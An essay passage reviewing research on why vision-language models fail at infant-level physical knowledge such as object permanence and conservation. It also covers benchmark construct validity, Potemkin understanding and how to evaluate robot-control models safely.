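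People rarely supply the missing information unprompted, but they did so much more often when asked. The team gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, two captions in 100 mentioned order in time and two used negation. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those numbers rose to 44 and 52.

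None of the four tasks tests permanence, conservation or support, the basic abilities in dispute. Two of the four weaknesses have also largely disappeared. OpenAI's o1 scored 97 percent or more on both spatial relations and order in time, although it got only 65 percent on negation. OpenAI hasn't published what data it used to train o1.

Reporting bias alone should lead models to overrate unusual things, as it did with murder, but in the tests with altered pictures they made the opposite error and reported four legs on a five-legged cat. Captions can't be the only source of that error, since nearly every photograph of a cat also shows four legs. Models also have the rule of conservation, but they apply it too widely. Their training more likely lacks cases in which the usual answer is wrong and only looking at the picture gives the right one.

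### Visual information that goes unused

Some researchers look for the cause inside the network. The image encoder might discard the information needed to answer a question, or the language model might receive that information but fail to use it.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested these possibilities on six visual tasks. In one, a point is marked on a picture of an object, and the model must say which of four points on another picture corresponds to it. The researchers compared each VLM's answers with a direct readout of its encoder, which bypasses the language model. The encoders did well, but the complete VLMs did far worse, often near chance, and their answers resembled the ones they gave without seeing the pictures.

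Fu and colleagues then checked three possible causes:

- Visual information might fade on its way through the network. It didn't, since probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder itself.
- The wording of the question might be at fault. The team let an optimiser find the best vectors to place before the question, which is more flexible than rewording it. This helped only a little, and the gain levelled off after one to five vectors.
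- The language model might not be using the information. When the team fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately, training the language model helped most.

Other results support this. Vo and colleagues could read the number of an animal's legs from the encoder even though the models answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues (*Seeing but Not Believing*, 2026) used a model's deep layers to find the relevant part of the picture, then masked the rest. This raised accuracy in four families of VLMs without further training.

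Language models can process some visual information well. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports an experiment on three VLMs in which researchers partly disabled the encoder, so that its patches carried less information about their surroundings. The language model largely made up for the loss. And if fine-tuning the language model fixes much of the problem, the network's design can't be the main obstacle. The architectural explanation is then partly about data, because training never required the model to use the information it had. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) includes this among its causes, noting that training doesn't teach models to change their answer when a decisive part of the picture changes.

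The design may matter more for hidden objects, because an image encoder has no memory of earlier frames and the rest of the model must combine them. The modified Qwen3.5 that followed a cup through fifty swaps seems to support this. But Ye and colleagues changed the design and the training together, so that result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Do the basics have to come first?

Li and colleagues hold that advanced skills are brittle without core knowledge. That would explain why high scores can collapse on altered items, but not why the core knowledge is missing, so their view needs one of the other explanations to complete it.

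*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dependence. A video generator that lets solid objects pass through each other can't produce a correct collision. This is convincing for generated video, because objects must be solid to collide, but less so for a VLM answering a question about a pulley, since the model may be able to answer from text in its training data.

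The order in which children learn skills doesn't prove that the later ones depend on the earlier ones either. Children walk before they read, but reading doesn't depend on walking. If Li and colleagues are right, training a model on basic abilities should improve its advanced ones, or at least make them more robust.

### Learning by doing

Infants drop things, pull cloths off toys and knock over towers, while a VLM in ordinary training does none of this. Piaget thought object permanence develops gradually through such actions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that children learn about causes by intervening in the world and watching the result.

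Intervening can give information that watching doesn't. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together, either because the lamp switches on the fan or because a hidden switch controls both. You can't tell which by watching, however long you watch, but you can by turning on the lamp by hand and seeing whether the fan starts. In statistical notation, P(fan on | lamp on) is the probability that the fan is on when the lamp is observed to be on, and P(fan on | do(lamp on)) is the probability that it is on when someone turns on the lamp. Only the second isolates the lamp's effect on the fan.

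Acting may help in learning object permanence, but some of this knowledge doesn't seem to require it. In looking-time studies, infants react to impossible events months before they search for hidden toys, and V-JEPA learned some expectations about hidden objects from video alone.

The case is stronger for causes, although a learner may not have to act for itself there either. A training set can include the outcomes of interventions that someone else carried out or a simulator computed. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained models to judge from pictures of block pyramids whether other blocks would fall if the red one were not there, and the models improved without moving any blocks. A direct test would compare a model that chose its own actions with one that saw recordings of the same actions, but none of the training studies discussed here does this.

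### Knowledge that is hard to call up

The retrieval explanation is based on Li and colleagues' finding that models performed better when the prompt described the concept. The researchers suggest that knowledge about objects is spread thinly across the network, while knowledge of a historical event may be stored in one cluster that a question can easily activate. On this view, knowledge about objects gets harder to retrieve as the network grows, which would also explain why larger models improve less on basic abilities.

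There is good evidence that models have trouble retrieving knowledge when the cue is a picture. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that models recalled about half as many facts about something when they had to recognise it from an image instead of reading its name. But these are encyclopedic facts, which Li and colleagues expect to be easy to find. The result therefore shows a general weakness in connecting pictures to knowledge, not one specific to basic knowledge.

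Difficulty retrieving knowledge probably accounts for part of the gap on some tasks, but there is little sign that models have a complete understanding of objects that the right prompt would elicit. If they did, the optimised vectors in the experiment by Fu and colleagues should have elicited much more of it. Giving models a definition of conservation also did not help them notice when an amount had changed.

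### Training on falling towers

All five explanations concern training, so the most informative experiments change the training and measure what improves. Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues did this in *Physics Context Builders* (2025) with PaliGemma-3B, a VLM with three billion parameters. Their dataset, Falling Tower, has 4,864 simulated pictures of stacked objects. Some questions are descriptive, such as how many objects there are or which one is above another. Others ask whether the stack will stay up.

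The team trained the model on one of two kinds of question, or on both. The table shows its percentage accuracy on two types of question.

| Training questions | Which object is above or below? | Will the tower stay up? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 39.1 |
| Description only | 100.0 | 39.1 |
| Stability only | 41.2 | 86.5 |
| Both | 100.0 | 87.6 |

After the model learned to describe the towers perfectly, its score for judging their stability stayed the same to the decimal, probably because it kept giving the same answer to every stability question. Training on stability improved the descriptions somewhat, but part of that gain may come from learning how to answer, since the untrained model scored below the guessing rate of 14.3 percent.

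This counts against the idea that a simpler skill automatically supports a harder one. But it doesn't test core knowledge, because naming the object on top of a stack isn't one of the abilities that Spelke and others consider innate.

The model came close to its best score on description with about a tenth of the training data, but its judgements of stability kept improving as the team added more. A skill that a model already has but fails to retrieve should appear quickly, as description did, so stability looks more like something the model had to learn.

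The team has only weak evidence for its report that the training carried over from simulated towers to photographs of real ones. On 20 photographs, the model's accuracy on tower stability was 65 percent both before and after training. A measure that penalises one-sided answers rose from 51 to 64 percent, so the model probably favoured one answer less heavily after training.

### Describing the scene for a larger model

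Balazadeh and colleagues also trained the small model to write a detailed physical description of a scene, then gave the description to a larger model (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Pro) along with the picture and the question. If the larger models reason well but perceive badly, a good description should prevent most of their errors.

It seemed to on simulated towers, where accuracy on tower stability rose from 60 to 85 percent for GPT-4o, from 53 to 85 for GPT-4o mini, and from 61 to 85 for Gemini. Suspiciously, the three models ended up within half a point of each other and just below the 88 percent that the small model reached when trained to answer the questions itself, so they may mostly have been repeating its judgement.

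The other test, CLEVRER, uses short videos of simulated objects colliding. Some of its questions ask what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-4o got 19 percent of these fully right without a description and 28 percent with one. PaliGemma-3B, trained directly on CLEVRER questions, got 68 percent. Better perception helped, as one would expect if VLMs fail to use visual information, but most of the gap between GPT-4o and PaliGemma-3B remained. Part of the reason may be that a description of what happened omits information the model needs to work out what would have happened instead.

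### Does the training transfer?

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested transfer more strictly. They made two tasks from the same coloured blocks in the same grey room. In the tower task, the model predicts whether a stack of two to seven blocks will fall. The second task is the pyramid task with the red block. Both depend on whether blocks have enough support, so a model that learned to judge support from one task should do better on the other.

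The base models, Qwen2-VL with two and seven billion parameters, scored around chance on both tasks. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures, the larger model scored between 61 and 91 percent on stack sizes it had trained on. People averaged 63 percent on the towers and 72 percent on the pyramids, so the model could match or beat them.

Models trained on towers of two to four blocks also did better than the base model on taller towers, though not as well as they did on short ones. But training on just one task, towers or pyramids, didn't improve performance on the other. Only models trained on both tasks did well on both, and they were also more reliable on photographs of real towers.

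If the models already had a general grasp of support that they couldn't retrieve, practice on one task should have made it available for the other. That didn't happen, which counts against the retrieval explanation. The data explanation fits better, since the models learned what their examples covered and learned it more robustly when the examples were varied. Li and colleagues could reply that a model without foundations would be expected to learn this narrowly. The experiment can't rule this out, because it added training to a finished model instead of starting with the basics.

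### A model trained on infants' recordings

In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did start with what infants see and hear. They trained a small VLM from scratch on SAYCam, 478 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three infants between 6 and 32 months old. Most of the speech comes from parents and other caregivers. The team kept the clips in which the speech matched the picture, about 138 hours, and then fine-tuned the model on 113,000 example questions.

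The test has ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children released in February 2025. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Infant-data model | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two pictures has more (simple shapes) | 50.0 | 99.7 | 88.9 | 98.2 |
| Match objects by orientation | 33.3 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Count up to 12 objects | 8.3 | 47.3 | 69.1 | 99.1 |
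| Match a word to one of four pictures | 25.0 | 32.4 | 95.0 | 91.8 |
| Where an object went, two choices | 50.0 | 54.6 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| Where an object went, exact answer | 12.5 | 38.1 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| All tasks | 31.8 | 63.9 | 87.6 | 93.0 |

The model did surprisingly well for its size, and it even counted better than GPT-4o, which scored 39 percent. But the good scores seem to come mainly from the example questions. On two tasks without examples, which resembled the word-matching and counting tasks, the model was close to guessing. With video from adults' head cameras in place of the infants', its overall score was 41 percent. (For the infants' video, the text of the paper gives 55 percent and the table 64.)

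The last two tasks in the table are the closest to object permanence. An object moves out of the camera's view, and the model says where it went. The infant-data model was barely above chance when there were two choices, although its score on the harder version shows that it had learned something. GPT-5, which wasn't specially trained on infant experience, came close to the adult scores on both. A model can pass this task by remembering where it last saw the object, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5 represents hidden objects. It does show that a model trained on web-scale data can do well on a toddler's memory task.

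The experiment also bears on reporting bias. Wang and colleagues replaced the caregivers' speech with captions written by GPT-4o and retrained the model. The overall score rose by only 1.5 points, and the two-choice score for vanished objects fell slightly. However, Kamath and colleagues found that captions written by a language model leave out much the same things as captions written by people, so the new captions did not remedy the bias.

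The model's weak result doesn't show that an infant's visual experience is not enough to learn from. The recordings average about 160 hours per child over 26 months, which is less than 2 percent of waking time if a child is awake for twelve hours a day. The model also got only the view from the infant's head, without the reaching and grasping that produced much of it. Too little data, a lack of action or the absence of innate knowledge could each explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

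### Training a video generator on hidden objects

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the largest attempt to teach permanence directly. They wrote 150 programs, 90 for permanence and 60 for solidity. Each program generated 10,000 animated training clips of one kind of event, such as a ball rolling through a tunnel or a turntable carrying three cups halfway round with a ball under one of them. In the test, a model gets the first half of a clip and must generate the second half, which contains the important event.

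The team trained Cosmos3-Nano, an Nvidia model with 16 billion parameters, and compared the result with thirteen other video models. Twenty people saw pairs of generated clips and chose the better one. The researchers converted 361 of these choices into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess, on which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The trained model got 1,680 and came third. The next best model that also continues a clip from its last frame got 1,457, so raters would prefer the trained model in about 78 percent of comparisons between the two.

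The trained model ranked first on scenes in which a screen covers several objects, and third both on objects that pass behind something and on objects in containers. It ranked eighth on collisions, even though it was good at keeping track of hidden objects and had also been trained on collisions. This is weak evidence against the view that object permanence supports everything else. The rankings for single types of event are rough because they rest on few comparisons.

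This study shows less about the effect of training than its title suggests. The team didn't rank the base model, so it's unclear how much of the rating comes from the new data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the models differ in design as well as training. Raters judged permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the text description. The test clips come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the study didn't test tasks the model wasn't trained on.

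### Which explanations fit the results

The data explanation has the most support. Small models of ordinary design improved from chance to well above chance on towers and pyramids once they had suitable examples, so their architecture didn't prevent them from learning these tasks. Similarly, Xie and Alanwar found that a little training on moving objects greatly improved V-JEPA 2's predictions about a hidden ball.

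Such gains are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any network improves at tasks it is trained on. The failures to transfer are more informative, because they suggest that the models didn't already have a general concept that only needed activating, and that a model can learn one basic skill without improving at a closely related one.

Unused visual information remains a good explanation for errors about things in plain view, such as an animal's legs. It complements the data explanation, because training on captions that can be predicted without visual detail does little to teach a model to use that detail. The idea that models need to act has hardly been tested on VLMs.

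The claim about missing foundations is still open because no one in these studies taught a model permanence before the usual large-scale training, as Li and colleagues propose. A test that would take less compute is to fine-tune a finished model on permanence alone. This is already possible with the clips that Zhang and colleagues released, which also include collisions and falling objects that can be used to measure any transfer.

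## What does a benchmark score show about understanding?

A person who passes a university physics exam almost certainly knows that a ball under a cup still exists. No examiner checks this, because the exam result makes it safe to assume. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Nearly everyone who can do the hard thing can also do the easy thing.
2. This person did the hard thing.
3. So this person can probably do the easy thing too, although nobody tested it.

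We can infer that a healthy adult who passes a physics exam understands object permanence, whether or not physics depends on it, because all healthy adults do. For a VLM, we need separate evidence that it understands permanence, and the evidence is often against it. GPT-4o got 97 percent of CoreCognition's tool-use questions right but only 53 percent of those on permanence, where guessing would get 40 percent. Its high tool-use score told us very little about whether it understood permanence, even if tool use isn't really a late-developing ability.

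### Construct validity

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers particular questions, but people usually want to know about something broader, such as reasoning or common sense. Social scientists call this a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, we can't measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct.

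Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the benchmark GSM8K as an example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. But the problems also require reading and arithmetic, so a model can reason well and still get the answer wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. Models also did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had entered their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

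The validity of a benchmark score depends on the claim it is used to support as well as on the test. A high score on the cup game is good evidence that a model can follow a cup. It is weaker evidence that the model understands object permanence, and much weaker evidence that a robot using the model would remember a child who has walked behind a sofa.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Some of the results were:

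| What the benchmark's paper did | Percent |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8 percent) were contested. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

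CoreCognition does everything in the table, but its conservation scores are still misleading. Comparing two tests of the same construct can reveal such a problem, because they should give similar results (convergent validity). Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 82 percent on conservation in CoreCognition and 92 percent in the rerun by Cai and colleagues, but it detected only 22 percent of the changes in amount on ConservationBench. The two tests can't both be good measures of whether a model understands conservation.

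A test should also correlate less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). Li and colleagues found that CoreCognition scores correlate strongly with scores on nearly all public benchmarks. This is a concern because it suggests that CoreCognition partly measures how good a model is overall.

### Why exams work for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake.

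They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

No person can answer all the questions in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way that no person does. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still fail on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

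Piaget tested conservation by asking children whether a row of objects still had the same number after it was spread out. This question is a good test of the concept in children, but a model biased toward answering "same" can pass it without understanding conservation. Piaget had no reason to test for this bias because children don't show it. Adding a matched control, in which the number does change, detects it.

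Mancoridis and colleagues tested how common the problem is by asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When the models then had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time on each task. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

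The models misclassified about 27 percent of the examples. The reported failure rate is 0.55 because the team doubled the figure so that 1 would mean guessing.

The team also ran an automated test in which a model answered a question from MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark), wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. The resulting rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so the grade was unexpected about 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, but it isn't a lower bound on wrong answers, because some disagreements come from the model grading a good answer incorrectly.

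The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people do. Many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but can't recognise a case of it, so reciting a definition may not show understanding in people either. Anticipating this objection, the researchers also required models to classify several examples correctly, which made later success only modestly more likely. The failure rates come from old models on text tasks, so they don't show how current VLMs would do.

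### When a low score hides an ability

Failing a test doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often forget this when they compare people with machines. For example, native English speakers stumble over sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. Babies drop their favourite toys as if gravity didn't exist, yet they look longer at an object that floats without support. They probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

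Researchers who study infants made progress by removing such obstacles. In the drawbridge experiment, five-month-olds only had to watch, not answer questions. A VLM taking a permanence test has to read a question, recognise the objects in a series of still frames, often count them or tell them apart, and match its conclusion to one of several options. A failure at any of these steps looks the same in the score as a failure to understand permanence.

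Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. The second would be easy for VLMs. Children could take Tan and colleagues' test with the same pictures the models saw, all resized to 512 by 512 pixels, and adults could play the cup game from one still frame per second. If people's scores fell to the models' level, the format would be the problem. Researchers took the third approach with V-JEPA, a video model, by measuring its prediction error.

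*Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (2026) shows how much having to rely on images can lower a model's score. People and models played the same 28 levels of a physical puzzle game, with up to four attempts per level. People passed 61 percent of the time, equivalent to about 17 levels. The best VLM without access to the game's data solved nine. When Gemini 3 Pro got the state of the game as text, it solved 23. The paper concludes that VLMs can describe Newton's laws but can't apply them to hard problems. That seems wrong for Gemini, which did apply them once it no longer had to rely on the picture. But the text also gave Gemini information that people had to judge by eye, so we can't conclude that it reasons about physics better than people do.

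Some failures can't be explained this way. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers taught Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he didn't need to speak, it was reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

The same standard works for models. Anyone who blames a low score on the test should identify the obstacle, remove it, and see whether the score rises. Otherwise the claim that the model understands can't be disproved. Giving models more frames or a definition of conservation didn't help on ConservationBench, so the 2025 models' failure looks more like Nim's than like a baby dropping a toy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has removed every obstacle.

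Researchers may also compare models with an ideal person instead of a real one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Adults got 88 percent of CoreCognition's permanence questions right, and 78 percent of BabyVision's cube-folding questions. A model that makes some mistakes on such questions may therefore do as well as people do.

### Does a model need human-like foundations?

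Some would object that none of this matters much, because a machine might become intelligent by a different route. Philosophers call an ability multiply realizable if different mechanisms can produce it. A pocket calculator, for example, can add without first learning to count. If intelligence is multiply realizable, children's development shows one way to reach it, and a model that skips some of the steps isn't necessarily defective.

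Li and colleagues reply that any intelligent agent may need core knowledge, since other animals have some of it too. If so, models will also acquire it, even through scaling. They add that people are our best example of robust intelligence, and that models which hallucinate and generalise poorly still seem to lack something.

This reply is in tension with their own results. They also argue that scaling alone won't give models core knowledge. Both can be true only if scaling alone won't produce general intelligence either, or if it hasn't gone far enough yet. That makes the theory hard to test for now. A model that could do nearly everything people can but still failed fair tests of permanence would refute it. Until such a model exists, a defender can say that the models tested aren't intelligent enough.

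The evidence from animals is also weaker than it looks. Animals share much of our evolutionary history, and they all survive by moving around among solid objects, so it isn't surprising that they know something about them. We can infer little from this about a system that mostly answers questions.

I think the objection shows that models don't have to learn in the same order as children, or by the same means. It doesn't show that they can do without the abilities. A kitchen robot has to act as if the knife hidden behind the toaster is still there. A learned sense of object permanence would be fine for this if it worked, and so would ordinary software that keeps a list of where everything is.

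### What robot control shows

Success at controlling a robot may not settle whether a model understands the physical world, even though a robot has to deal with real objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

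The successes were spread very unevenly across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

Very little of this tests object permanence. Nothing important is hidden when the robot plays the piano. A robot carrying a box may lose sight of the shelf it is heading for, but it can turn its head to find the shelf again, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the shelf while it is out of view.

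Two of the tasks involve pouring. In one, the robot has to get at least 150 millilitres of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5 percent. A model can do this by pouring steadily and watching where the water goes, so the task doesn't test conservation, the understanding that the amount of water stays the same when it moves to a container of another shape. Failing the laundry task doesn't show that a model lacks an infant's understanding, because it may fail only because cloth is hard to handle.

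A test on real robots comes closer to measuring object permanence. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), covers Ember-0, a set of sixteen tasks for a two-armed robot from the company XDOF. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of trials, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. In one task, the robot has to find a marker pen hidden under something. In another, it has to pull a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, much as toddlers pull in a toy with a stick.

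Finding the pen would show that the model can search for something it can't see, which Piaget's six-month-olds didn't do. But the model reads in its instructions that there is a pen to find, whereas an infant has to remember the toy without help. The 41.2 percent score is also an average over all sixteen tasks, so it doesn't show how often the search succeeded.

A model's score on robot tasks also depends on the equipment around it. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that was already trained. As in Firestone's argument, a low score may come from how the model is connected to the robot. Part of a high score may also be due to the controller.

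*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6-Astra on twelve benchmarks and eight robot set-ups. The model got nearly perfect scores on several simulated benchmarks when it was given demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps. But it often struggled to tell whether an action had worked, and it couldn't reliably recover from serious or irreversible mistakes. In a more realistic test, it focused on the current step and lost track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

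People leave refrigerators open too, so leaving one open doesn't prove that the model lacks a concept. But the error resembles the failures on hidden balls and poured liquids, where the model also doesn't keep track of the state of the world. For someone sharing a kitchen with the robot, it makes little difference whether the cause is a missing concept or poor attention.

### What a careful evaluator should report

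Many of the disputes over the reversed developmental order would have been easier to settle if the original papers had included a few more numbers. A careful report on a physical or developmental ability would give:

- Scores on matched controls, and pairwise accuracy as well as the average.
- The chance level for the measure it actually uses, which is lower for pairs than for single questions.
- Scores with blank images and with no images. If they are close to the normal score, the model may not be using the pictures. It's worth running both, because a blank picture can itself suggest an answer.
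- Children's results on the same questions, by age. Without them, the labels "early" and "late" come from other tasks. Tan and colleagues' data show why single questions matter: children did relatively better at addition than models did, and relatively worse at fractions. Their project plans to extend its tests to children aged two to five, which would help with the ages most in dispute.
- The exact model, the date, the reasoning setting and any tools, such as the Python that the newer models could use on BabyVision.

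Bean and colleagues also recommend reporting error margins, analyzing typical mistakes, and including a set of unpublished questions that can't leak into training data. They suggest that researchers include the checklist as an appendix and explain why they skipped any item. Few benchmarks will meet all of these recommendations, but matched controls and blank images are easy to add and have changed the conclusions more than anything else on the list.

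### From exam scores to physical safety

An expert-level score on a written or visual exam is poor evidence that a model can safely control a robot. We can assume that a qualified nurse carrying hot drinks around a ward knows that a patient behind a curtain is still there, but we have to test a model for this knowledge. The tests should take place in conditions like those the model will work in, and should include objects that go out of sight and objects that move or change while hidden.

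The number of trials matters too. If a model succeeds n times in a row, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at the usual 95 percent level) is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on the piano, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 26 percent. Thirty successes in thirty attempts would lower that limit to nearly 10 percent. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those in the trials.

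Success rates also treat all failures alike, although knocking over a pan of hot oil is worse than dropping a sponge. Many also count a task as a success however many mistakes the robot made first. On RoboDojo, one of the simulated benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 percent, when it had ten times as many steps to correct itself. According to the same study, extra steps are much harder to turn into successes on real robots, because of safety limits and because the surroundings keep changing in the meantime. A safety evaluation should therefore report how often the first attempt goes wrong, how much damage it does, and how often the robot eventually succeeds.
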